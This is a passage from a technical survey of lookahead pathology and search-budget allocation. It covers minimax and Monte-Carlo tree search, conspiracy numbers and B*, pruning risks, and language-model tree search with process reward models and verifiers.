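Wilson and colleagues compared error-minimizing minimax with ordinary minimax and the product rule, which treats scores as probabilities of winning and multiplies them. They used a board-splitting game that Judea Pearl invented. The board is a grid of 1s and 0s. Players take turns dividing what remains into equal parts, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, and keep only one part. The last remaining square decides the winner. In 10,000 games with randomly filled boards and an evaluator that was wrong at random 10% of the time, only error-minimizing minimax did not get worse as it searched deeper. With a more natural evaluator, which counts the winning squares left on the board, the product rule did slightly better than error-minimizing minimax, and both did better than ordinary minimax.

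Better decisions at single positions do not guarantee many more wins. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tried a similar method of combining scores as probabilities. The method made significantly more correct decisions than minimax in Pearl's game, but won only marginally more of the 3,200 games the two methods played against each other.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, tested error-minimizing minimax further. In 5,000 board-splitting games with a random error rate of 20%, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a search depth of 7. They also took boards whose neighbouring squares had similar values and randomised some of the squares. With the square-counting evaluator, error-minimizing minimax began to outperform minimax only when each square had about a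 50% chance of being randomised.

Their other test used Kalah, an African game in which players move seeds between pits. Error-minimizing minimax won more games than minimax at every search depth, over 10,000 random games each. But Zuckerman and colleagues had simplified the rules and chosen the algorithm's error setting of 0.2 by trial and error. They also gave both methods the same search depth rather than the same time, which favours error-minimizing minimax. Ordinary minimax can use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect the choice, but error-minimizing minimax has to visit those branches to calculate its errors, so it searches less deeply in the same time.

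The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Wilson and colleagues note that an evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. If it always mislabelled two moves together, searching them would have an error of e, instead of 1 − (1 − e)² for two losing moves or e² for two winning ones. Searching one move ahead would then neither raise nor lower the error. The algorithm also has to infer from noisy labels whether a position has a winning move. Zuckerman and colleagues saw its accuracy dip slightly between depths 7 and 9, and the dip vanished when they supplied the true situation at each position.

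### Why chess programs gain from depth

Chess programs improved greatly as faster computers let them search deeper, so chess must violate at least one assumption of the models in which deeper search increases error. Researchers disagree about which violation matters most.

#### Similar positions

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, attributed the difference to how similar nearby positions are. In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, because each move changes the board only a little. In Pearl's game with a randomly filled board, two positions that follow from the same one have independent values.

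Nau compared this game with a version that has the same moves and the same square-counting evaluator but gives neighbouring squares similar values. To build the second version, he assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the game tree and put a 1 in a square if the moves leading to it had a positive total. The table shows how often minimax chose correctly at positions 14 moves from the end where one of the two moves won and the other lost. The figures for the first game come from exact calculation, and those for the second come from a simulation of 3,200 games.

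| Search depth | Random squares | Similar neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

The jump at depth 13 occurs because the search looks far enough ahead to determine the result. Until then, searching deeper in the random game made decisions worse, even though the evaluator scored later positions more accurately. Applying the evaluator directly to the next positions gave the correct choice 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 94.7% with 3 left. An evaluator that improves towards the end of the game is therefore not enough to prevent deeper search from making decisions worse.

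The four cases in the table from Wilson and colleagues help to explain why similarity matters. In a part of the tree where one player wins whatever happens, that player always has two winning moves and the opponent always has two losing ones. If the leaf error is 10%, a level where both moves lose raises the error to 19%, but the next level, where both moves win, cuts it to 3.6%. Two more levels take it to 7.1% and then 0.5%. Parts like this are rare in a random tree, so errors are less likely to cancel.

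Whether deeper search helps depends on the number of moves per position as well as on whether the squares are random. In his 1983 paper, Nau proved that under certain conditions on the evaluator, pathology occurs whenever the branching factor is large enough. In simulated random-board games, at positions seven moves from the end, searching to depth 5 instead of 1 raised the share of correct decisions from 76.2% to 81.1% with two moves per position, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% with five. When neighbouring squares were similar, the deeper search raised the share from 96.9% to 99.8% even with five moves per position.

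#### Early endings

Pearl accepted that strong similarity could remove pathology but doubted that chess has enough of it. As Sadikov and colleagues report, he observed that a bad enough move can abruptly spoil almost any chess position. He credited the success of minimax to blunders and traps that end the game early, because a deeper search finds more of these endings and their results are known with certainty. According to Nau's 1983 paper, Pearl calculated that without such endings, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with each further level to avoid pathology. When Pearl added endings at random throughout the tree, the pathology disappeared. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes this as a threshold effect, in which a pathological tree becomes normal once each position is likely enough to end the game.

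#### Graded scores

Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2006) questioned treating positions and scores as simply won or lost. If an evaluator's numerical errors have the same typical size everywhere, it will misjudge which side is winning more often in close positions than in one-sided ones. For example, if its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one pawn, it will give the wrong sign 31% of the time when the true advantage is half a pawn, but only 0.1% of the time when it is three pawns. Beal's model leaves out this difference because it uses a constant rate of win-or-loss errors.

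They also studied how many distinct scores an evaluator needs to avoid pathology. According to Wilson and colleagues, the number was fairly low when the values of neighbouring positions were related, but it grew exponentially with the branching factor when the values were independent. Chess evaluators use thousands of distinct scores, and Luštrek, Gams and Bratko suggested that this is a likely reason chess doesn't show pathology.

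#### A worse score can still give a better choice

Sadikov and colleagues tested these ideas on a chess endgame in which White has a king and rook and Black has only a king. A database gave the exact number of moves to checkmate for all 28,056 distinct positions. They added random errors to these numbers and measured what happened as White searched up to 32 plies ahead (a ply is a move by one player).

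This endgame has both related positions and many traps, since White can easily lose the rook. Yet deeper search often made the backed-up scores less accurate and did not clearly improve them. Most of the extra error was a shift in one direction, which arises because White chooses the move with the lowest estimated number of moves to checkmate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average shift, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for evaluators whose initial errors had a standard deviation below three moves.

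White's actual play with these evaluators also improved with depth, up to a limit that depended on the initial error. A shift that affects all moves about equally doesn't change their ranking. With initial errors of five moves or more, White could not force checkmate within 50 moves at any depth. Greater depth could therefore improve a fairly good evaluator but could not make up for a very poor one, and the error in the scores was misleading in both cases.

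#### Combining the explanations

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tested several of these factors together in simulated trees. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' summary, pathology was more likely and more severe with a higher branching factor, fewer distinct scores and less similarity between nearby positions. Nau and colleagues treated some other proposed causes, such as unusually reliable positions in the tree, as special cases of similarity.

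The experiments also found pathology in real games. In two chess endgames, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. A modified form of Kalah was pathological throughout the game when the branching factor was high enough. These results fit the claim by Wilson and colleagues that deeper search does harm in some positions even in games where it helps on average. An average can therefore mislead a team that cares about a particular kind of case.

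### Search without an opponent

Pathology also occurs when a single agent plans a route or solves a puzzle, with no opponent whose best reply can reverse the result. In the same experiments, Nau and colleagues found it in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. *Thinking Too Much* describes pathology as a practical problem in pathfinding. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a pathfinding study that found some degree of it in more than 90% of its problems.

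The cause is less clear than in two-player games. Many planning programs use admissible estimates, which never overstate the remaining distance to the goal. *Thinking Too Much* credits Luštrek with showing that such estimates prevent pathology if they are also consistent from one step to the next, but Zuckerman and colleagues say Luštrek found pathology even then. *Thinking Too Much* also cites Sadikov and Bratko, who found that pessimistic estimates, which never understate the distance, prevented pathology in the 8-puzzle. A property that prevents pathology in one problem may therefore not prevent it in another.

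### Monte-Carlo tree search

Minimax examines all moves to a fixed depth, apart from those it can safely prune. Monte-Carlo tree search instead grows its tree one position at a time and spends more effort on promising moves. Each round, it follows moves down the tree to a new position, evaluates that position, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the way. In UCT, the most widely used version, the program follows the move with the highest value of

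average result + c × √(log n(position) / n(move)).

Here n(position) is the number of visits to the current position, and n(move) is the number of visits to the position after the move. The second term favours moves with few visits, and c controls how strongly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether UCT can also make worse decisions when it searches more. They built artificial games in which every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each other move is a losing one with probability γ, called the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move from a won position keeps the win, to 1, where only one does.

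They proved that with γ = 1 and a budget of N positions, UCT is pathological if c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. For a search of 1,000 positions, that threshold is about 8,500, whereas the standard form of the rule uses √2, or about 1.4, for results between 0 and 1. At such a high setting, the bonus for rarely visited moves outweighs the results, so UCT expands the tree evenly in all directions.

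The harm then comes from averaging. With γ = 1 and two moves per position, 1 of 1 positions is won immediately after a correct move and 0 of 1 after a wrong one. One level deeper, the counts are 2 of 2 and 1 of 2, and two levels below that, they are 6 of 8 and 5 of 8. The difference is one position at every level, so after ten levels it is 1 in 1,024. Minimax with a perfect evaluator would always choose correctly, but an average over the tree also counts positions that only a blunder could reach.

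The theorem concerns the limit in which the two shares become equal. At any finite depth, a small difference remains, which an average over complete levels could in principle detect. In experiments, however, Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology with true values as scores when c was high, and at settings well below those the theorem requires.

Their main experiments used games 50 moves deep and budgets from 10 to 100,000 search rounds, with 500 games for each combination of settings. To make the scores realistic, they drew them from the distribution of static evaluations by Stockfish, a strong chess program. With γ = 1, UCT made worse decisions with more search at every value of c and every branching factor they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and c was high. With γ = 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning also made worse decisions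 when it searched deeper, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more. This happened even though the scores were finely graded, so having many distinct scores does not always prevent the problem.

Chess positions can have critical rates this high. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth and estimated that 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had rates above 0.9. But the model keeps the rate constant, while in chess many later positions have rates near 0 and many others have rates near 1. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game, although memory limits restricted those tests to small boards. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that more search can harm a standard method under symmetrical rules. But they did not test UCT's decisions in a real game, so their results do not show that more search harms the programs people use for chess or Go.

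### A checklist before paying for more depth

The same considerations apply when a deeper evaluation means checking the steps of a plan or following several lines of a language model's reasoning. Before adopting it, a team can work through these questions:

1. Does the deeper evaluation reach a result that is more reliable than the current score? Running a program against good tests is like reaching the end of a game. If the deeper stage only applies the same evaluator to later steps, the remaining questions matter more.

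2. Can one mistaken label overturn the result? A ten-step plan is sound only if every step is sound. If a checker wrongly faults 5% of sound steps, independently, it rejects 40% of sound ten-step plans. A single check of the whole plan that wrongly rejects 10% would keep more good plans, though it might also let more bad ones through.

3. How often does a small change reverse the true outcome? A team can take a sample of good candidates, try the available alternatives at each step, and count how many lead to failure. A high share, combined with many alternatives, is a warning sign for both minimax and averaging.

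4. Does the method discard useful differences between scores? Converting each score to pass or fail before combining them treats a doubtful pass like a clear one. It is safer to keep the graded scores and apply the threshold at the end.

5. Do the evaluator's errors recur along a line of play or reasoning? If they do, formulas that multiply error rates will misstate both the benefit and the harm. The labelled sample used to measure shared error can also show how often the evaluator is wrong about two successive steps.

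6. Do decisions improve when the team tests several depths on the same labelled cases? The comparison should count correct choices, because the endgame experiments showed that scores can get worse while choices get better. It should also give each method the same total cost. Small tests are unlikely to detect moderate harm. With 100 separate cases at each depth, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 9 percentage points, while the first level of search in Beal's example costs about 3. Using the same cases at every depth usually narrows the margin.

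7. Does depth help some kinds of case and hurt others? If so, the team can keep the shallow result for the kinds where it is more accurate and search further on the rest. It should choose this rule on one labelled sample and check it on another, since small groups can appear to benefit by chance.

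## Choose which lines to examine more deeply

Searching deeper helps in some parts of a search tree and does harm in others, so a schedule needs a way to distinguish them. *Controlled Conspiracy Number Search* (Lorenz, 2000) showed that the benefit of searching a tree depends on how many separate lines of play support its result. Lorenz later published the proof with Burkhard Monien.

### Separate proofs of the same result

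As in Beal's model, every position is won or lost, and the evaluator mislabels each leaf independently with probability e. But the tree can have any finite shape, and only the errors are random.

A strategy for one player specifies a single move at each of that player's turns and covers every reply the opponent could make. If every leaf it can lead to is a win for that player, the strategy proves that the player wins from the root. Two strategies are leaf-disjoint if they share no leaves. The relevant number, k, is the size of the largest set of leaf-disjoint strategies that prove the root's true value. Lorenz proved that the chance that minimax gets that value wrong shrinks in proportion to e^k as e approaches zero.

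For example, suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each, giving four leaves. If White wins after the first move whatever Black replies, but always loses after the second, there is one proof that White can win, and it uses two leaves. Mislabelling either leaf makes the first move look lost, so the chance of error is about 2e. If White also wins after the second move whatever Black replies, there are two proofs with no leaf in common. The search then goes wrong only if the evaluator mislabels at least one leaf under each move. There are four pairs with one leaf from each move, and both leaves in a pair are mislabelled with probability e², so the chance of error is about 4e².

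| What supports the result | Exact error | With e = 10% | With e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static evaluation of the root, no search | e | 10% | 1% |
| One winning move, one losing move | (2e − e²)(1 − e²) | 18.8% | 1.99% |
| Two winning moves | (2e − e²)² | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Three winning moves | (2e − e²)³ | 0.7% | 0.0008% |

Lorenz calls a leaf critical if changing its value alone would change the root's value. A tree has no critical leaves exactly when it has at least two leaf-disjoint proofs. He calls these trees useful to search, and says that with a nearly perfect evaluator, searching any other tree is worse than evaluating the root directly. That is true if there are two or more critical leaves, because the error after searching is then about e times their number. With exactly one, searching can still help slightly, as in the one-move searches with a single winning move, where it cut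 the error from 10% to 9%.

The number of separate proofs matters much more than the total number. Suppose White's only winning move allows two replies. After one reply White has a thousand ways to win, and after the other there is a single leaf. White has a thousand winning strategies, but they all depend on that leaf, so the error stays close to e.

The theorem applies only when e is small enough, and how small depends on the tree. If Black has 30 replies to each of White's two winning moves, each proof has 30 leaves. With e = 1%, a proof contains at least one mislabelled leaf 26% of the time, and the search is wrong 6.8% of the time despite the two separate proofs. Searching this tree starts to help only when e falls to about 0.1%. Because the branching factor does not appear in his theorem, Lorenz conjectured that people greatly overrate its importance. The example suggests that this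 is true only for very accurate evaluators, which fits Nau's proof that a large branching factor can cause pathology.

The errors also have to be independent. Suppose two proofs each consist of a single leaf with a 1% error rate. Both leaves are wrong 0.01% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 0.5% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the extra proof only halves the error rate.

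Doerr and Lorenz, in *Error propagation in game trees* (2006), extended the theorem to games with numerical values, where a strategy proves a property of the root, such as that its value is at least 3. They also added chance nodes, such as dice rolls, whose value is the average over the possible outcomes. Leaf-disjoint strategies still protect the result in these games, but they aren't necessary, because averaging can offset an error. For example, suppose a player needs an average of at least 0.5 from a roll with three equally likely outcomes, each worth 1. If the evaluator scores one outcome as 0, the average is still 0.67, so it has to get at least two outcomes wrong to change the result. That happens 2.8% of the time when e is 10%. Yet every strategy has to cover all three outcomes, so no two strategies are leaf-disjoint.

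### Conspiracy numbers and B*

These results suggest looking deeper into lines that could support a decision without relying on the leaves already examined. If an answer to a mathematics problem depends on one derivation, solving the problem by another method can provide a second proof, while checking the same steps again adds little.

Conspiracy numbers, which David McAllester introduced in 1988, measure this kind of support. The conspiracy number of a value is the smallest number of leaves whose scores would have to change to give the root that value. In an example from Lorenz, Black's replies to White's first move score 5 and 2, and the replies to White's second move score 3 and 4. The moves are therefore worth 2 and 3, and the root is worth 3. Changing the 2 to a 5 would raise the root to 5, so 5 has a conspiracy number of 1. Lowering the root to 1 would require changing one score under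 each move, so 1 has a conspiracy number of 2.

A program can calculate these numbers from the leaves upward. Only one move has to improve to raise the value of a position where White moves, so the program takes the smallest number among the moves. Every move worth more than the target has to get worse to lower the value, so the program adds their numbers. If at least n leaves would have to change to give the root some value, there are n strategies with no leaves in common that each rule that value out.

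A fixed-depth search guarantees only a conspiracy number of 1, so a single wrong leaf can change the decision. Conspiracy number search expands the tree one leaf at a time until every alternative value has a conspiracy number above a chosen minimum. It picks leaves that could still move the root towards the most distant plausible value. The true values are unknown, so the search uses the evaluator's scores to count the strategies that appear to prove the result. Lorenz hopes these scores reproduce the structure of the true values well enough.

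The method worked well in tactical chess positions, where one move is clearly better than the rest. In quieter positions, it could search to great depth for a proof that did not exist. The Chessprogramming wiki explains that each position needs a conspiracy number for every possible score, so fine-grained scores make the search inefficient and unstable. This is a serious drawback because good positional play needs such scores, which can also help prevent lookahead pathology. A later version, also described in the wiki, counts only the changes needed to move the root's value by a fixed margin.

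Lorenz's own version looks for several leaf-disjoint strategies that put a lower limit on the value of the best move, and several that put an upper limit on each alternative, without trying to establish the root's exact value. His chess program P.ConNerS used this method on 160 processors to win a grandmaster tournament in Lippstadt in 2000. *Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search* (Lorenz, 2002) describes it as the first program to win a high-ranked grandmaster tournament. But it's hard to tell from one victory with that much hardware how much the choice of lines contributed.

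B*, a search algorithm that Hans Berliner published in 1979, also stops once one option is clearly best, even if its exact value is unknown. It gives each position an interval that should contain the true value, and stops when one option's lower limit is at least as high as the upper limit of every other. Suppose option A has an interval of 5 to 9, B has 3 to 7, and C has 1 to 4. C's upper limit is below A's lower limit, so there is no reason to examine C further, however uncertain its value. The algorithm can either examine A to try to raise its lower limit to 7, or examine B to try to reduce its upper limit to 5. It is sensible to choose whichever seems to take less work.

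The two methods protect against different mistakes. B* accounts for how large an error might be but relies on every interval being correct, so one bad interval can make it stop with the wrong option. Conspiracy numbers measure how many leaves would have to be wrong to change the choice, but not how wrong each is likely to be. After a search finds a winner, the Scrabble program Maven makes B* more cautious by widening all the intervals slightly and searching again. If a team uses B* to compare 20 candidates with independent 95% intervals, at least one interval will miss the true value 64% of the time. The team can use wider intervals, and it can also require separate support for the winner before it stops.

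### Move ordering and late move reductions

Chess programs also use quick searches to decide where to use slower ones. Alpha-beta pruning can skip more lines when the program examines strong moves first. If the program has already found that one move is worth 3, and the first reply to another move brings that move down to 2, it can skip the remaining replies. If it examines the weaker move first, it doesn't yet have the 3 to compare against and may need to examine every reply to both moves.

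With b moves per position and a search d moves deep, plain minimax examines b^d leaves. According to Lorenz, alpha-beta with ideal ordering examines only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. With 30 moves per position and a depth of 4, ideal ordering reduces 810,000 leaves to 1,799. The worst ordering examines all 810,000 but gives the root the same value. Under exact pruning, therefore, a bad ordering can take 450 times as long, but it does not change the answer.

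Programs order the moves using clues that take little computation. They often try captures first, then moves that allowed them to skip lines elsewhere in the tree. They also search repeatedly to increasing depths, trying the best move from each search first in the next one. In the example, ideally ordered searches to depths 1, 2 and 3 examine a total of 1,018 leaves. That is more than half as many as an ideally ordered search to depth 4 examines, but the extra work is worthwhile if it prevents a search of several hundred thousand leaves.

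Late move reductions rely more heavily on the ordering. The program

1. orders the moves by a fast guess;
2. searches the first one or two to full depth;
3. searches the remaining moves less deeply;
4. searches a later move again to full depth if its shallow result is better than the best result so far.

Suppose there are 30 moves, and a full search of one move takes 100 units of effort while a shallow search takes 10. Searching every move in full takes 3,000 units. Searching 2 in full and 28 shallowly takes 480. If 3 of the shallow results are surprisingly good, searching those moves again in full brings the total to 780.

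The saving comes with a risk that alpha-beta alone does not have. If the ordering puts the best move outside the first two in 20% of positions, and the shallow search fails to reveal it in 30% of those, the program never fully searches the best move in 6% of positions. Overrating a move in the shallow search adds only 100 units of effort, because the full search can correct the error, but underrating one can make the program miss the best move. The shallow search should therefore be more likely to overrate moves than underrate them. As with audits of passed outputs, a team can estimate how often the schedule misses the best move by running full searches on a random sample of the moves that received only a shallow search.

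### Which lines are safer to discard

Forward pruning discards some moves without searching them. *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) showed that how much harm this does depends on whose moves the program discards.

If a program discards only its own moves, it can underestimate a position but never overestimate it. If it underestimates the best move but evaluates the second-best correctly, it will still choose one of those two, because no worse move can appear better than it is. If it discards only the opponent's replies, it can overestimate a position. It might then choose the worst move because it discarded the reply that refutes that move, even if it evaluated the best move correctly.

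Lim and Lee simulated a million random games for each setting, with five moves per position, and discarded three randomly chosen moves in each game. The program almost never chose the fourth- or fifth-best move when the discarded moves were its own, but did so much more often when they were the opponent's. Discarding the program's own moves also did better in a small preliminary study in chess, although Lim and Lee called for more detailed experiments.

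The same asymmetry applies when a team checks a plan. If the team leaves out one of its own alternatives, it may end up with a less attractive plan, but if it leaves out a way the plan could fail, it may approve one that does not work. Considering fewer alternatives is therefore a safer way to save effort than checking fewer possible failures.

Mistakes far from the root also add up. Lim and Lee proved that, in a tree where each position has b successors, changing the value of one randomly chosen position affects the value two levels up with a probability of at most 1/b. But the lower level has b² times as many positions, so if the pruning error rate is the same everywhere, the number of errors grows faster than this probability can offset. To keep the error at the root constant, the pruning error rate has to fall exponentially with depth. In their simulations, which started from a pruning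 probability of 10% at the root, lowering it by one or two percentage points per level did not stop the errors from growing, but dividing it by a constant factor every two levels could.

This suggests discarding moves more freely near the root than near the leaves. However, the simulated programs discarded moves at random, while a real program would discard the moves that looked weakest, so its errors could follow a different pattern.

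### Tree search with language models

Language models can use tree search to solve a problem step by step. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates the resulting partial solutions, and the search continues from the best. Best-of-N instead generates complete solutions and scores only those. Tree search can abandon a bad start early, but it relies on the scorer at every step, so there are more points at which a scoring mistake can discard the right line.

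The accuracy the scorer needs depends on how often the model finds a complete solution without guidance. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the solution. Best-of-N draws 64 solutions and, if any are correct, picks a correct one 80% of the time. Tree search draws six proposals at each step and keeps one, so it scores 60 proposals in total, about as many as the 64 solutions best-of-N scores.

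| Proposed steps that are correct | Chance that 64 solutions include a correct one | Success of best-of-64 | Scorer accuracy per step for tree search to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | 6% | 4.8% | 75% |

The last column gives the chance that the scorer keeps a correct step when at least one of the six is correct. At 70%, repeated sampling usually produces a correct solution, so tree search, which could discard the correct line at any of ten steps, needs a very good scorer to do better. At 50%, repeated sampling almost never produces a correct solution, so tree search can do better with a much weaker scorer. Keeping several partial solutions instead of one would reduce the risk of losing every correct line, but it would require more scoring. The calculation assumes that scoring errors at different steps are independent. A scorer that consistently rates the same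 wrong approach highest may discard every correct line, even in a wider search.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) gives similarly mixed evidence. Qu notes that in earlier work, lookahead search with a process reward model, which scores individual steps, could do worse than best-of-N with the same budget. But in Qu's own tests, beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step, did better than best-of-N.

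Qu's method tries to reduce the number of times the search uses the process reward model, on the assumption that this is the main cost. It works in three stages:

1. Simple rules reject proposed steps that break explicit constraints, such as those that use an undefined symbol.
2. A cheap ranking combines an estimate of the distance to the goal with a learned prediction of which steps the process reward model will accept.
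3. The process reward model checks only the top-ranked steps, and the number it checks varies with how widely the cheap scores are spread.

The rules resemble exact pruning because they discard only steps that break a known constraint. The ranking is selective, so a correct step near the bottom may never be checked.

The tests used 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from 2024, as the generator.

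| Method | Average number of checks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 42.4% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Step-by-step search, checking every proposal | 64 | 45.0% |
| With the rules | 58 | 47.6% |
| With the rules and ranking by distance, fixed number of checks | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

According to Qu's abstract, the method uses 44% fewer checks than the alternatives, but going from 64 to 44.8 is a 30% reduction. The accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over beam search is uncertain. With 500 problems, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 6 percentage points if the two sets of results were independent.

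Qu attributes the last improvement in the table to varying the number of checks. But the full method also adds the learned prediction to the ranking, so the results do not separate the two effects. Qu also argues that close candidates benefit most from extra checking, yet with a positive weight on the spread, the formula for the number of checks gives fewer checks to steps with nearly equal scores. B*, by contrast, would keep examining the leading options while their intervals overlapped.

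Making fewer checks does not make each check more accurate. In Qu's method, the process reward model alone decides whether to accept a step, so any wrong step it accepts becomes part of the solution. Better allocation of checks also cannot help when the generator never proposes a correct step, which Qu observed most clearly on the hardest problems. Replacing the 1B generator with Llama 3.2 3B raised accuracy at every budget, reaching 67.0% with 128 generations per problem.

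## Divide the budget between more candidates and closer evaluation

Even a well-directed search fails if none of the candidates it examines is good. With a fixed budget, a team can produce more candidates, which makes it more likely that one of them is very good, or evaluate each candidate more often, which makes the team more likely to recognise a very good one.

### More candidates or more scores for each

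Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and each evaluation adds an independent normal error with variance σ². A team draws N candidates, scores each one n times and keeps the one with the highest average. The correlation between a candidate's average score and its true value is

ρ = τ / √(τ² + σ²/n).

Let m(N) be the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's average score is therefore expected to lie m(N) × √(τ² + σ²/n) above the mean. Part of that lead is luck, and only a fraction ρ² of it reflects a better true value. Multiplying the two gives

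expected true value of the winner = m(N) × ρ × τ

above the average candidate. Producing more candidates raises m(N), and scoring them more often raises ρ.

The table applies this formula to a budget of 100 evaluations, assuming that producing a candidate uses none of the budget. The results are in units of τ.

| Allocation | Error variance a quarter of true variance | Equal to true variance | Four times true variance |
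|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, scored once | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 50 candidates, scored twice | 2.12 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 25 candidates, scored 4 times | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 candidates, scored 10 times | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.30 |

When the two variances are equal, scoring 50 candidates twice each is the best of the four options. Going from 25 candidates to 50 raises the expected maximum by 14% and lowers the correlation by only 9%, but going from 50 to 100 raises the maximum by 11% and lowers the correlation by 13%. With a more accurate evaluator, scoring 100 candidates once each is best, and with a noisier one, scoring 25 candidates four times each is better. The differences near the optimum are small, so a rough estimate of the noise is usually enough.

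A larger budget also favours more scores per candidate, because m(N) grows more slowly as N increases. With 1,000 evaluations and equal variances, 200 candidates scored five times (2.51) do slightly better than 500 scored twice (2.48).

The optimum moves in the same direction when producing candidates also uses part of the budget. If an evaluation takes one unit and producing a candidate takes four, 100 units cover 20 candidates scored once each, with an expected value of 1.32, or 10 candidates scored six times each, with 1.42. Scoring 14 candidates three times each takes 98 units and raises the expected value to 1.48.

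A team may not know in advance how many candidates a task needs. ADAP, an algorithm by Dughmi and colleagues, sets the number as it runs. It increases the numbers of candidates and checks in doubling steps, and always checks the highest-ranked candidates first. Its guarantee assumes that candidates with higher scores are more likely to pass the check.

### When candidates are simply right or wrong

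The normal model suits answers that vary in quality. For answers that are either right or wrong, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a different formula. Let A be the share of candidates that a verifier accepts, and C the share that are both correct and accepted. If the system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, its chance of success is

(C/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

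The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which sets an upper limit that adding candidates cannot raise. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate.

For example, suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Ten candidates give a 66% chance of success, and twenty give 69%, which is the maximum for this verifier. With ten candidates, halving the verifier's false-accept rate to 5% raises the chance of success to 75%. At this point, a team would gain more from a better verifier than from more candidates.

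New candidates can also add less than their average success rate suggests. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The expected share based on each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

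Iyengar also tested whether asking more judges helps, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and eight language-model judges. The system called judges at random and accepted an answer if most calls approved it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, making nine calls instead of one raised success by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. For a third of the wrong mathematics answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer, so a majority vote tended to confirm the mistake.

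Extra calls raise the ceiling only if they lower the ratio of false accepts to true accepts. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine increased that ratio: acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5%, while acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of 3%. On GPQA, the ratio fell, because acceptance of wrong answers dropped by a quarter and acceptance of correct answers rose by 7%.

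Even when extra evaluator calls help, they use budget that could go toward more candidates. If each call and each candidate uses one unit, a budget of 160 units covers 80 candidates with one call each or 16 candidates with nine calls each. On GPQA, always using nine calls per candidate scored 3.8 points below the best allocation in hindsight, averaged over a range of budgets, and always using one call scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, the shortfalls were 1.7 points with nine calls and 0.1 points with one.

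Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chose the allocation from a labelled pilot on half of the questions. On the other half, it came within 0.1 points of the best allocation for both sets. The pilot had to preserve the link between the judges' errors and question difficulty. When Iyengar used the judges' average error rates instead, the formula predicted that nine calls would gain 10.0 points with 64 GPQA candidates, about twice the actual gain.

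Moving effort between tasks can also help. The formula assumes that the submitted candidate is chosen at random from those the verifier accepts, so once one has been accepted, generating more doesn't improve the chance of success. In simulations based on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the savings on unsolved problems, and choosing the generator again after each rejection, raised success by an average of 0.56 points.

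### Why an even split wastes effort

Each allocation in the table for the normal model gives every candidate the same number of scores. But most candidates are so far behind the leader that a few scores can rule them out, and the difficult comparisons are among the leaders. Statisticians call the problem of dividing evaluations among candidates "best-arm identification", after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each candidate is an arm, each evaluation is a pull, and the aim is to find the arm with the highest average after a fixed number of pulls.

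Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure how hard this is by the gaps between candidates. If a candidate is worse than the best by a gap Δ, telling them apart takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/Δ². The total effort is therefore roughly proportional to

H₁ = the sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates,

where the best candidate's own gap is its lead over the runner-up.

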